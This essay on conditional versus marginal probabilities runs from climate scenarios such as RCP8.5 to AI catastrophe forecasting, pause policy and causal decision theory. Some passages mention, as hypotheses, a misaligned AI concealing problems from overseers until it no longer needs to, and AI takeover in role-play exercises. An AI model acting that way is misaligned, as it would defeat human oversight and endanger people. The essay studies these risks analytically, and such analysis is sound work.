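Fixing someone else's decision or a natural process at a single convenient value can cause harm. Before Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, federal and state planners in Louisiana used only one scenario for the coast, in which the sea kept rising at its past rate, although the IPCC was projecting that the global rate could increase two- to fourfold over the century. The planners had no control over the sea, so they should have considered several rates.

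### The argument over probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, which six modelling teams had built from four "storylines" about the coming century. The storylines differed in how far the world globalised and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from below the level at the time to about five times that level. Using 35 of these scenarios, the IPCC projected that global temperatures would rise by between 1.4°C and 5.8°C over a hundred years if there was no climate policy. It described the scenarios as "equally sound" but said explicitly that this did not mean they were equally likely.

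The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001. According to O'Neill (2003), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections*, he wanted experts to give subjective probabilities because policymakers would otherwise make up worse ones. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely. Emissions depend on human choices about families, diets, farming and technology. They argued that experts would need probabilities for each of these and for all the ways they might interact, and that the result would be "spuriously constructed 'expert' opinion" in place of honest uncertainty.

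Schneider's prediction about users came true two weeks after that reply appeared, when Wigley and Raper (2001) published a probability distribution for warming. They noted that the IPCC had given no likelihoods and therefore counted all 35 scenarios as equally probable, which gave a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C without climate policy. This range is narrower than the IPCC's, but counting scenarios weights each storyline by how many versions of it the modelling teams happened to write. If one team had added five more variants of a coal-heavy century, the warming estimate would have risen even though neither the world nor anyone's knowledge of it had changed.

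*Global-Change Scenarios* reviews the objections to giving scenarios probabilities and finds some stronger than others. One objection is that storylines have vague boundaries. There is no agreed point at which a "globalised" world becomes a "regionalised" one, so it's unclear which futures a probability for either would cover. This is a real difficulty, but a smaller one when a scenario only describes the path of one number. The probability that emissions in 2100 will exceed 30 billion tonnes of carbon, for example, has a clear meaning.

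Some critics also worry that people will react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this problem largely intractable, and call probabilities of future climate change "always subjective, conditional and provisional". The US report treats this as a smaller problem. A forecast of global emissions would undo itself only if it greatly changed its readers' behaviour and those readers had a great deal of influence on global emissions, which few readers of climate reports have.

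The deepest objection is that nobody can know the probability of a social future. The reply, which seems right as far as it goes, is that demographers and economists routinely publish probabilistic forecasts of population and growth, and that a forecaster who knows less should give a wider range. That range may be too wide to be useful. Lempert and colleagues (2004) also note that decision-makers may be justified in expecting this century to differ in important ways from the last, which would make past trends a poor source of probabilities. Some methods of choosing a policy don't require agreed probabilities.

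The US report concludes that the case for assigning probabilities to scenarios is strongest when a scenario mainly provides one or two numbers, and weakest when it is a rich narrative. The IPCC's 2000 scenarios were an awkward case because they began as narratives, but most users took only the emissions figures.

O'Neill proposed a compromise in which the storylines have no probabilities, but outcomes within each one do. Income growth this century is hard to predict, partly because nobody knows whether trade barriers will rise or fall. It is easier to predict within a storyline in which they fall. O'Neill applied this approach to population. For each storyline, he turned a qualitative description such as "high fertility in developing countries" into a probability distribution for birth rates, did the same for deaths and migration, and calculated the resulting distributions of population and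 emissions. He argues that people should be able to judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones, as long as the conditions are relevant to the outcome. This is plausible for population, because demographers understand well what follows from a given birth rate.

### "Plausible", on certain assumptions

O'Neill is also the second author of the 2026 scenario paper, which still gives no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have made probabilistic projections of emissions, but say these rely on "subjective judgments that are not widely shared". They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning it has a non-negligible likelihood. They set no numerical threshold, so one expert might draw the line at 5% and another at 0.1%.

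The scenario designers do rank the scenarios roughly by likelihood. The High scenario has to be "as high as plausible" and the Very Low scenario as low as plausible, so the designers expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. They leave it to other researchers to assign probabilities.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also acknowledge that they judge all seven scenarios plausible on the assumption that climate change has no effect on society. This matters most for High, where the effects would be largest. If severe heat and flooding would slow the economy or frighten governments into cutting emissions, then emissions would be unlikely to stay on the High path until 2100, even if nothing else stood in the way. High-to-Low allows for this, since they suggest that its sharp turn in mid-century could be a response to observed damage. Estimating the marginal probability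 of High would require removing the assumption first, which they don't try to do.

### Why the price of a tonne needs weights

Anyone who has to produce a single number from a set of scenarios needs weights for them. The usual example is the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. If a new standard for car engines costs drivers $150 for every tonne it saves, it passes only if the social cost is above $150.

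To calculate the social cost, economists compare the same future with and without the extra tonne. Another fraction of a degree usually does more harm in a hotter world, so the damage from that tonne depends on what everybody else emits. In an invented example, an extra tonne might do $100 of damage if global emissions turn out low, $200 if medium and $400 if high.

| Weights on low, medium and high | Social cost per tonne | A $150 standard |
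|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 10% | $180 | passes |
| 60%, 39%, 1% | $142 | fails |
| One-third each | $233 | passes |
| Medium only | $200 | passes |

A regulator who refuses to assign weights and uses only the medium scenario is still giving that scenario a weight of 100%, which is a stronger assumption about the future than any in the other rows. The social cost of carbon is "marginal" in both the economic sense, as the cost of one additional tonne, and the probabilistic sense, as an average over the ways the background may turn out. The regulator fixes only the extra tonne, which is what the regulation affects.

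The weights have to come from probabilistic projections of emissions. Economists have made these since at least 1983, when William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe used ranges instead of single values for the inputs to a model of energy use and economic growth, such as population growth, productivity and the ease of switching fuels. The model then produces a distribution of emissions instead of one path. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite three recent projections, by Liu and Raftery (2021), Moore and colleagues (2022) and Rennert and colleagues (2022).

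Such a distribution is only as good as its input ranges and the model that connects them, and both are matters of judgement. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that the output therefore never captures all of the uncertainty. That is a good reason for regulators to test several sets of weights, but not to do without weights altogether. In the table, testing several sets would show them that the decision about engines depends on how much weight they give to low emissions.

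### RCP8.5

The best-known misreading of a climate scenario concerns RCP8.5, published in 2011. The name refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100. The scenario assumes an enormous expansion of coal use, and its designers placed it near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

So RCP8.5 was a high case among scenarios without climate policy. Many scientists and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual" and wrote about its consequences as what would happen unless the world changed course. Someone who saw a 30% chance of a century without climate policy, and who read the 90th percentile as a 10% chance of emissions at least that high in such a century, would have given those emissions only about a 3% chance overall. Even the 10% is a misreading, because the percentile describes published scenarios, and a path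 can be common among them because modellers copy it. *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that modellers often borrow from earlier scenarios or test a new model by making it reproduce an old one.

Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the "business as usual" label in 2020. By then the scenario had a successor, SSP5-8.5, with similar warming. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the older scenarios, wrote that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. President Trump then attacked the old scenario as a failed projection.

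A conditional projection fails if the condition comes true and the outcome doesn't. People have not emitted what RCP8.5 describes, so its warming figure remains untested, and nothing in the 2026 paper suggests it was wrong. Hausfather ran four generations of the highest scenario through the same version of the FaIR climate model. The scenarios used in the three previous rounds of IPCC reports all gave between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming by 2100, while the new High scenario gave 3.3°C. Because the model was the same, the whole difference comes from emissions. High has about half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100.

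The criticism has some merit when applied to people who presented RCP8.5 as a forecast. They left out the scenario's conditions, and it would have been a poor forecast because it assumed so much coal use.

The same mistake leads people who welcome climate policy to exaggerate its success. Warming in 2100 reaches about 4.6°C in SSP5-8.5 and 2.9°C in the Medium scenario, a difference of 1.7°C. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of this to progress in reducing emissions, measured from an average no-policy baseline of around 3.6°C. The remaining 1.0°C or so comes from starting at SSP5-8.5, which was never a likely outcome, so a minister who claimed the full 1.7°C would be taking credit for avoiding something that probably wouldn't have happened.

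Some critics go further and say that RCP8.5 was never plausible. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already challenged its assumption of a return to coal. The official wording, "have become implausible", implies that it used to be plausible. The dispute is partly about what people could have known in 2011. Solar power and batteries have become far cheaper since then, which nobody could have been sure of at the time. Both sides can agree that a coal-heavy century never deserved most of the weight, but it may have deserved some then and almost none now.

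Extreme scenarios are easier to defend as stress tests, which can be useful even if the scenario is very unlikely. Van Vuuren and colleagues want to use the High scenario for questions such as whether known ways of adapting would still work and whether parts of the climate system would pass a tipping point. *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that officials in health, safety and national security routinely plan for severe risks with a probability far below 1%.

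Studies of very hot worlds also remain relevant because the climate may be more sensitive than the median estimate. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of teams that model such scenarios, notes that warming could therefore still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new High scenario. The top of High's range is 4.4°C, close to the middle of the range for SSP5-8.5. A study of how 4.5°C of warming would affect harvests is still useful, even if it used an emissions path that nobody considers plausible any more.

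The defence doesn't extend to adding up expected damage, which requires weights. The US report also warns that people tend to give an extreme scenario too much probability, either because it is vivid or because they assume the developers wouldn't have included it if it were unlikely. It makes developers responsible for stating "loudly and consistently" that such a scenario is different. Many developers also avoid offering an odd number of scenarios, because readers treat the middle one as the forecast. CMIP7 has seven, with Medium near the middle.

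### How far the comparison with AI holds

Estimates of AI catastrophe can have the same two layers, as they do in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the Delphi study. Climate research suggests that this is a respectable way to work, but that people can drop the condition and treat the result as a forecast. This happened with RCP8.5 over several years, and with the Delphi results within days, when newspapers left out "business as usual".

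AI researchers could also copy climate science's use of a common set of scenarios. Climate groups all run the same seven scenarios, so if two models give different results for the Medium scenario, the difference comes from the models. Each AI study uses its own conditions and definition of catastrophe, which is a large part of why their figures are hard to compare.

But the inner layer is much weaker for AI. FaIR's 841 versions rest on well-understood physics and have to agree with more than a century of measurements. There is no tested model that takes a quantity of computing power and returns a probability of catastrophe. Experts supply that step from judgement, and they disagree enormously even when they agree about the condition. The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration still differed by a factor of more than 170 on the assumption that highly capable AI arrives. (These are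 probabilities and the climate ranges are temperatures, so the two can't be compared exactly, but nobody would call High's 2.6°C to 4.4°C a disagreement of that kind.)

In climate science, much of the uncertainty about the decades after 2050 comes from emissions, and fixing emissions removes that uncertainty, while fixing the pace of AI leaves most of the disagreement unresolved. O'Neill's argument that conditional probabilities are easier to judge probably still holds for AI, since a narrower question is seldom harder, but conditioning helps much less when nobody can confidently say what follows from the condition.

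The background also changes faster for AI than for climate. The CMIP7 team first met in June 2023, published the design in April 2026 and released the emissions data that September. The team could take three years because emissions change slowly. The scenarios start from observed emissions in 2023, and the designers expect them to differ little before 2030. Even so, the previous set, which modellers finished between 2015 and 2017, looked dated when the IPCC completed the report based on it. AI can overtake expectations much faster, as it did on the virology test in the study of biological risk. An AI scenario that took three years to agree would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

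Finally, climate modellers can leave the effects of the hazard out of their scenarios and let others add them later. This distorts the high-emissions paths somewhat, but carbon dioxide has no direct influence on energy policy, and its damage builds up over decades. With AI, the hazard and the response affect each other much more directly. A frightening accident could cause a pause within months. AI systems may do much of the safety research, as Scott Alexander hopes, and may also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. A scenario with rapid progress and no change in safety work or regulation might therefore be nearly impossible.

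Forecasts of AI risk are also more likely than emissions forecasts to affect what they forecast. According to the US report, this effect is unimportant for global emissions because it would require readers who were both easily influenced and very powerful. But a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and their leaders read AI risk estimates and publish their own.

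## How does mixing the two mislead decisions about AI?

Sound estimates can still lead to a bad decision if someone quotes a conditional figure as a forecast after the condition has failed, or measures a policy against an alternative that nobody is choosing. In AI policy, the mistaken assumption is usually about the growth of computing power or the actions of governments or rival developers.

### "If trends continue"

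The condition in "If compute trends continue, the risk is 8%" refers to a different rate of growth once the trend has changed. The research group Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over three years, sixfold annual growth would multiply the computing power sold each quarter by 216, compared with about 16 for 2.5-fold growth.

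Suppose an adviser wrote in early 2024 that the risk of catastrophe by 2030 was 8% if sixfold growth continued and 2% if growth fell to 2.5-fold (both percentages are invented). A minister who quotes "8% if trends continue" from the file today as a forecast is using an estimate whose condition no longer holds. The minister may also take "trends" to mean the current trend, and so believe that 2.5-fold growth carries an 8% risk, when the adviser's estimate for that growth rate was 2%.

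The adviser might not stand by the 2% either, because "the trend" depends on the measure and the starting date. Epoch AI estimates that total available computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so slower growth worldwide need not mean slower growth at leading companies. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

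Few forecasts cover how AI would progress if compute grew more slowly. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI suggested that AI capabilities could soon improve more slowly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had said they could keep expanding one important kind of training at the same rate for only another year or two. By July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, saw signs that progress was speeding up instead. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the length of coding task AI can complete seems to be growing faster than exponentially, though the best-known test has become too easy to be sure. A fall in one measure of compute growth is therefore a weak reason to cut a risk estimate. Compute growth may also slow further. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five of the largest cloud companies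 were on course in the third quarter of 2026 to spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

How badly an old trend misleads depends on whether the risk figure has a date. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a "takeoff", in which a leading country goes from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. Gan assumes that at full speed, with computing power doubling every six months, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calls these two figures scenario inputs, not estimates, and takes them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives them "for the sake of example".

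Growth of 2.5-fold a year means doubling about every nine months. Using that rate in Gan's equations, with nothing else changed, lengthens the takeoff to almost 21 months.

| | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | 20.7 months |
| Chance of catastrophe by month 18 | 75% | about 35% |
| Chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff | 75% | about 73% |

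Most of the danger in Gan's model comes in the last few months, when the systems are most capable, so a delay of less than three months halves the risk by month 18 but hardly changes the total. Under the slower trend, "75% within 18 months" would be badly wrong, but "75% by the end of the takeoff" would be nearly right. The slower trend may not be the relevant one, because a doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, which matches the figure for OpenAI.

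### Compared with what?

In the earlier invented example of a pause in AI development, the risk of catastrophe was 7.4% if someone imposed a pause and 14.8% if someone ruled one out. The marginal estimate was 11.1%, because governments had a 25% chance of pausing anyway. A pause lowers the risk by 7.4 percentage points compared with ruling one out, but by only 3.7 points compared with the marginal estimate.

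The larger benefit applies to a president whose decision settles whether there is a pause, because refusing one means there will be none. The smaller benefit applies to an outsider, such as a foundation estimating the value of a guaranteed pause, because governments may still act if the foundation does nothing. Few outsiders can guarantee a pause, but a campaign that raised the chance of one by ten percentage points, whether or not danger signs appear, would lower the risk by 0.74 points.

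In the example, guaranteeing a pause adds only half of its full benefit, rather than three-quarters, even though governments are only 25% likely to pause by themselves. They mostly pause when danger signs have appeared, and a pause then prevents far more risk than a pause in a safe world, so the pauses that people already expect provide the other half of the benefit.

An analyst can also take the starting point from one comparison and the benefit from the other. Subtracting 7.4 points from the marginal estimate of 11.1% gives a risk of 3.7% with a pause. The correct figure is 7.4%, twice as high. The marginal estimate already includes the governments' likely response, so the subtraction counts that response twice.

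The choice of comparison can also change which policy looks best. Suppose a pause would do harm, for example by delaying medicines, and an official considers that harm as bad as a five-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of a pause | Risk plus cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a pause | 14.8% | 0% | 14.8 |
| Pause whatever happens | 7.4% | 100% | 12.4 |
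| Leave governments to respond as forecast | 11.1% | 25% | 12.3 |
| Pause if, and only if, danger signs appear | 8.8% | 30% | 10.3 |

An immediate pause looks clearly worthwhile if the alternative is certain inaction, but it is very slightly worse than the response forecasters already expect. A government that could reliably pause when it saw danger signs would do better than either. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend a similar strategy, in which governments avoid overregulating now but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

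The last row assumes that the signs are visible in time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI smart enough to understand its situation might hide the problem until it no longer needed to. If governments noticed the danger in only half the cases where it existed, the total for the last policy would rise from 10.3 to about 12.6, and pausing regardless of the signs would be slightly better. Anyone who says "we can always respond later" is assuming that governments are certain to notice the danger and act. An official who plans to wait therefore needs to estimate how likely that is.

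### Self-defeating forecasts

A marginal estimate can be low because the forecaster expects people to respond to the danger. If readers take the low estimate to mean that there is little danger, they will see less reason for the response it depends on. Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk can be misread this way, since he would put the risk at about one in three if humanity did no more than it does now.

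Suppose, leaving the danger signs aside, that the risk is 7.4% with a pause and 14.8% without one, and that governments will pause only if the published risk is above 10%. A forecaster who is 90% sure of a pause publishes an honest estimate of the overall risk, 8.1%. Governments then don't pause, so the risk is 14.8%. If the forecaster publishes 14.8% instead, governments pause and the risk falls to 7.4%. No single figure can be right here, because publishing anything up to 10% makes the risk 14.8%, and publishing anything higher makes it 7.4%. The two interventional estimates, one with a pause and one without, stay correct whatever governments do.

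Real governments don't have such a sharp threshold. If the chance of a pause rose smoothly with the published risk, some figure would remain accurate after governments reacted to it. To calculate that figure, a forecaster would need to know exactly how governments react, which nobody does. The figure would also depend as much on those reactions as on the dangers of AI, which makes it an odd thing to ask a forecaster for.

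*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, 2026) describes a similar loop in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Forecasts of early arrival attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while forecasts of late arrival may discourage investment or make people complacent. The loop can be useful. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, and the semiconductor industry then planned around it, partly because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

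Sarma and colleagues also point out that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because a bare 20% chance doesn't show whether a particular action would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies. That would also deal with the complacency, provided one of the policies is "no further response" and people quote its figure with the others.

### A tripwire that assumes research continues

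In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes writing a conditional forecast into law. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, "conditional on current/planned R&D continuing". If the estimate passed a threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

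Forecasters have to assume that research continues, because otherwise the tripwire could defeat itself. Suppose the risk is 12% if research continues and 2% under a pause, and the threshold is 10%. Forecasters asked for the overall risk would expect the regulator to pause, so they would report about 2%. The tripwire wouldn't fire, research would go on, and the risk would be 12%. If they assume instead that research continues, they report 12% and the tripwire fires. For the same reason, Abaluck has regulators decide when to end a pause by looking at what the risk would be if research resumed. A successful pause would lower the current risk to 2%, so regulators who looked at that figure would lift the pause at once.

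The wording leaves one way for the problem to return. Once a tripwire exists, research that continues for another year is research that regulators have decided not to stop, which is itself evidence that nothing alarming turned up. Suppose there is an even chance of alarming evidence during the year. If research carries on regardless, the risk is 20% in the alarming case and 2% otherwise, or 11% overall. But if regulators would stop the research in nine out of ten alarming cases, the risk conditional on research actually continuing is

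(0.05 × 20% + 0.50 × 2%) / 0.55 = 3.6%.

The 3.6% is a correct conditional probability, but it would not set off a 10% tripwire. The regulator needs the 11% estimate. Abaluck could fix this by telling the forecasters to assume that research continues whatever they later discover, which would make the estimate interventional.

Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what different regulations would achieve are, in principle, more relevant to a decision. But those forecasts would depend heavily on the details of each regulation, so he settles for a forecast that can show that some action is needed without showing which. This seems reasonable for a warning, but it means that a high estimate alone can't justify a pause, because the risk might be nearly as high with a pause in place.

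"Planned R&D" also needs a definition, because a company could lower its estimated risk by promising safeguards that it never introduces. Abaluck's worked example is hard to manipulate in this way because it specifies the deployment of a future OpenAI model by June 2028 without certain named biosecurity safeguards, followed within about a year by an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people. But if OpenAI did plan to use the safeguards, the figure would estimate the risk of omitting them and would be a poor guide to the risk of the plan.

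AI might also make such forecasts poorly. In Abaluck's comparison, the best language models of 2025 and 2026 forecast about as accurately as the median member of the public, but less accurately than superforecasters. He would therefore supplement their forecasts with human ones and first test the models on more frequent events, such as model release dates and benchmark results. Both steps are sensible, but they would leave the most important forecasts untested, because a pause would remove the condition needed to score them.

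### When every developer takes its rivals as given

AI developers also choose the conditions for their risk estimates, often by comparing themselves with one another. The safety frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, include comparisons with competitors' models. A developer that asks how much risk its model adds to a world that already contains rival models is treating its rivals' conduct as fixed. The resulting estimate can be accurate for one company making one decision, but this approach misleads when all the companies use it at once.

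In an invented example with three developers of equal size, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if all three race, 8% if one slows down, 5% if two do, and 1% if all three do. Each developer assumes that the other two will race, and correctly concludes that slowing down would lower the risk by only two percentage points. If each decides that this reduction isn't worth the business it would lose, all three race. Slowing down together would have lowered the risk by nine points, though adding up their separate assessments would suggest a reduction of only six.

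Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but it calculated what its restraint would achieve if the others raced, and then treated that condition as a prediction that they would. The others are racing partly because they made the same prediction about it. A developer that saw an even chance of both rivals following its example would expect a risk of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8%, or 4.5%, if it slowed down, so its restraint would reduce the risk by 5.5 percentage points. The developer may well doubt that anyone would follow, but it needs to estimate that chance instead of assuming it is zero.

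Kokotajlo's team has watched people make this mistake in exercises where they play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they could not safely align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies continued because they expected their competitors to continue too.

The companies and their staff know about the problem. OpenAI has written that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI. IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Coordination changes the condition behind the risk estimate, so that each party can assess its own restraint together with everyone else's.

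### Safer at home, riskier worldwide

Gan models the same question for countries. A leader begins its takeoff about six months before a follower, which advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. Either can cause a catastrophe, and the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation based on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan uses the 40% figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

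Gan tests several rules that the leader might impose on its own developers. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to hold the current danger at a fixed level. An "R&D-model lag" makes developers do their research with AI models from some months earlier. If one ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65% and the lag lowers it to 68%, but both rules raise the global risk when the follower is racing.

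| Leader's policy, with the follower racing | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The ceiling and the lag slow progress mostly late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower can then almost catch up while both countries have highly capable systems. Under the ceiling, the follower's share of the global risk rises from 13 points to 47. If a government announced that "our ceiling cuts the risk from 75% to 65%", its figures would hold only if no rival could cause a catastrophe.

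The 97% is conditional too, because it applies only if a rival races. If the only alternative were a world without a rival, the ceiling would lower the risk by 10 points without a rival and raise it by 17 points with a racing one, so it would raise the average risk if the chance of a racing rival were above 37%. For the lag, the break-even chance is about 50%. A government can't tell from Gan's results alone whether the actual chance is above or below these thresholds.

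The reversal also depends on what happens when the first country finishes its takeoff. In the middle column of the table, that country then ends the danger from both, for example because it can intervene against the other. Gan calls this a substantive assumption and also reports results without it. In those results, the ceiling makes almost no difference and the lag helps slightly, but the risk stays at 86% or more under every policy in the table. Cutting capability research to 0.85% of compute, with 25% still going to safety, would lower the risk to 67%, but the follower would catch up just as the leader finished.

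In the model, restraint by one country backfires when the slowdown comes at the wrong time, but an early pause with safety research greatly lowers the risk in the middle column, and so does limiting capability research throughout the takeoff. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk ceiling because it saves the slowdown for late in the takeoff, when better AI can help with safety research. However, the ceiling that Gan tests doesn't respond to the follower. The project's ceiling would start from whatever the United States could achieve if China didn't regulate, and the government could relax it if China sped up.

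The follower in Gan's model doesn't respond to policy either. It picks up fewer new ideas when the leader slows down, but it never chooses to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe, and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. When both countries pause for 24 months in Gan's model, the global risk falls to 7% if the first arrival ends the danger. The unilateral figures are right for a government that is sure its rival will race. Using them to forecast the effects of American restraint assumes that it wouldn't persuade any other country to slow down.

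### Reading a plan as a prediction

Readers can easily make the same mistake with scenarios, as they did with RCP8.5 in climate science. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare as "a scenario forecast", a detailed account of one possible future. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. It has a similar format and a date in the title, but the AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

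Someone who took 2040 for the group's forecast would wrongly think the group had become much more relaxed. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if there had been no government action. Kokotajlo's own median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and the 80,000 Hours interview puts the chance of the plan, or something like it, at only 5–20%.

The interview also gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. Quoted without the condition, that would make Kokotajlo sound less worried than the median attendee of the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders. But he thinks that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. If we take 60% as the risk in every future without the plan (an invented figure), and give the plan a 10% chance, the marginal estimate is

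0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 60% = 55.5%,

nearly four times as high.

Estimates "under Plan A" can refer to different plans. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a 7% risk of AI takeover under its Plan A, which requires the most political will, and a 75% risk under Plan E, which involves almost no dedicated effort. Kokotajlo's 15% is also a risk "under Plan A", but the plans and the outcomes differ, so comparing 7% with 15% doesn't show who is more optimistic.

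*AI 2040* also mixes two kinds of condition. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that America makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while other countries behave as the authors think they would. China's agreement in the story is therefore a prediction of how China would respond to a serious American offer, not evidence that America will make one.

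Recommendations and predictions are harder to tell apart in the scenario's details. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything apart from the main recommendations is by default a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them, and that his team could have made this clearer. For example, Americans in the scenario receive a "citizens' dividend" from AI-created wealth, and foreigners receive a smaller one. The team recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the smaller amount for foreigners is their guess at what America would do, and they would prefer equal payments in the long run. A critic who attacked the inequality as part of the proposal would be mistaking a forecast for a recommendation.

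The team's exercises have the same structure. In about ten of roughly 100 games, the organisers stipulated at the start that America and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, though not always. In about two of the ten, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, and they learned little about alignment over several years. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. The better average describes what players do once the two countries want a deal, so combining it with the other 90 games into an overall forecast requires a separate estimate of how likely the countries are to want one.

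## Which conditions should an estimate fix, and which should it average over?

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A is useful to a government that could help bring the plan about. An insurer can't do that, so it needs an average over futures with and without the plan. The general rule in causal decision theory is to fix the act under consideration and average over everything the act can't influence.

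### The rule

For an act a, the rule is

U(a) = Σₖ P(K) u(a, K).

Each K is a full description of the circumstances that matter to the outcome but that the act can't influence, such as how hard AI systems are to control. The Ks don't overlap, and between them they cover every possibility. P(K) is the decision-maker's probability for those circumstances, and u(a, K) is how good the result would be if she did a in them. U(a) is the average value of the act, and the best act has the highest U. (The examples below count losses, in percentage points of risk, so the best act has the lowest total.)

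The weight on each K is P(K) for every act a, not P(K | a). In the earlier pause example, danger signs therefore keep their overall probability of 30%. An official who instead used 72%, the probability of danger signs given a pause, would reject the pause only because it is bad news. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis, 1988), a reprint of the 1981 paper that set out this formula, calls such reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news".

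Other philosophers had reached similar rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted outcomes by the probability of statements such as "if I did this, that would happen". In 1980 Brian Skyrms proposed averaging over the factors outside the agent's influence. Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that these versions agree under certain assumptions.

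Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes there is a fact about what each act would lead to, but there may be no such fact for chance events, such as how an untossed coin would have landed. If there isn't, Gallow points out, the formula wrongly permits paying $100 for a bet that can win only $1. Lewis's K only has to specify the chances, so it can describe a world where the risk of catastrophe is 4% with a safeguard and 10% without one, and leave open whether the catastrophe happens.

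### What the act influences has to respond

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He wrongly assumes that studying can't affect whether he passes. An official could make the same mistake about AI by arguing that a safeguard is useless if a catastrophe is coming and unnecessary if it isn't.

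Skyrms's version of the rule avoids this with a second average inside the first:

u(a, K) = Σᵣ P(r | a, K) u(a, r, K),

where r is something the act influences but doesn't settle, such as how companies respond to a law. The probability of r depends on the act, while the probability of K doesn't.

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that makes AI developers liable for accidents. Growth in computing power has a 60% chance of being fast, with or without the law. The law would raise the chance that developers test their models thoroughly from 20% to 70%. Thorough testing halves the risk of catastrophe, from 10% to 5% if growth is fast and from 2% to 1% if it is slow. The risk with the law is

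0.6 × (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10%) + 0.4 × (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2%) = 4.4%,

and the same calculation without the law gives 6.1%. An analyst who held developers' conduct fixed at today's level would conclude that the law does nothing, because changing their conduct is how it works. One who assumed that all developers would test thoroughly would put the risk at 3.4% and overstate the benefit by 60%.

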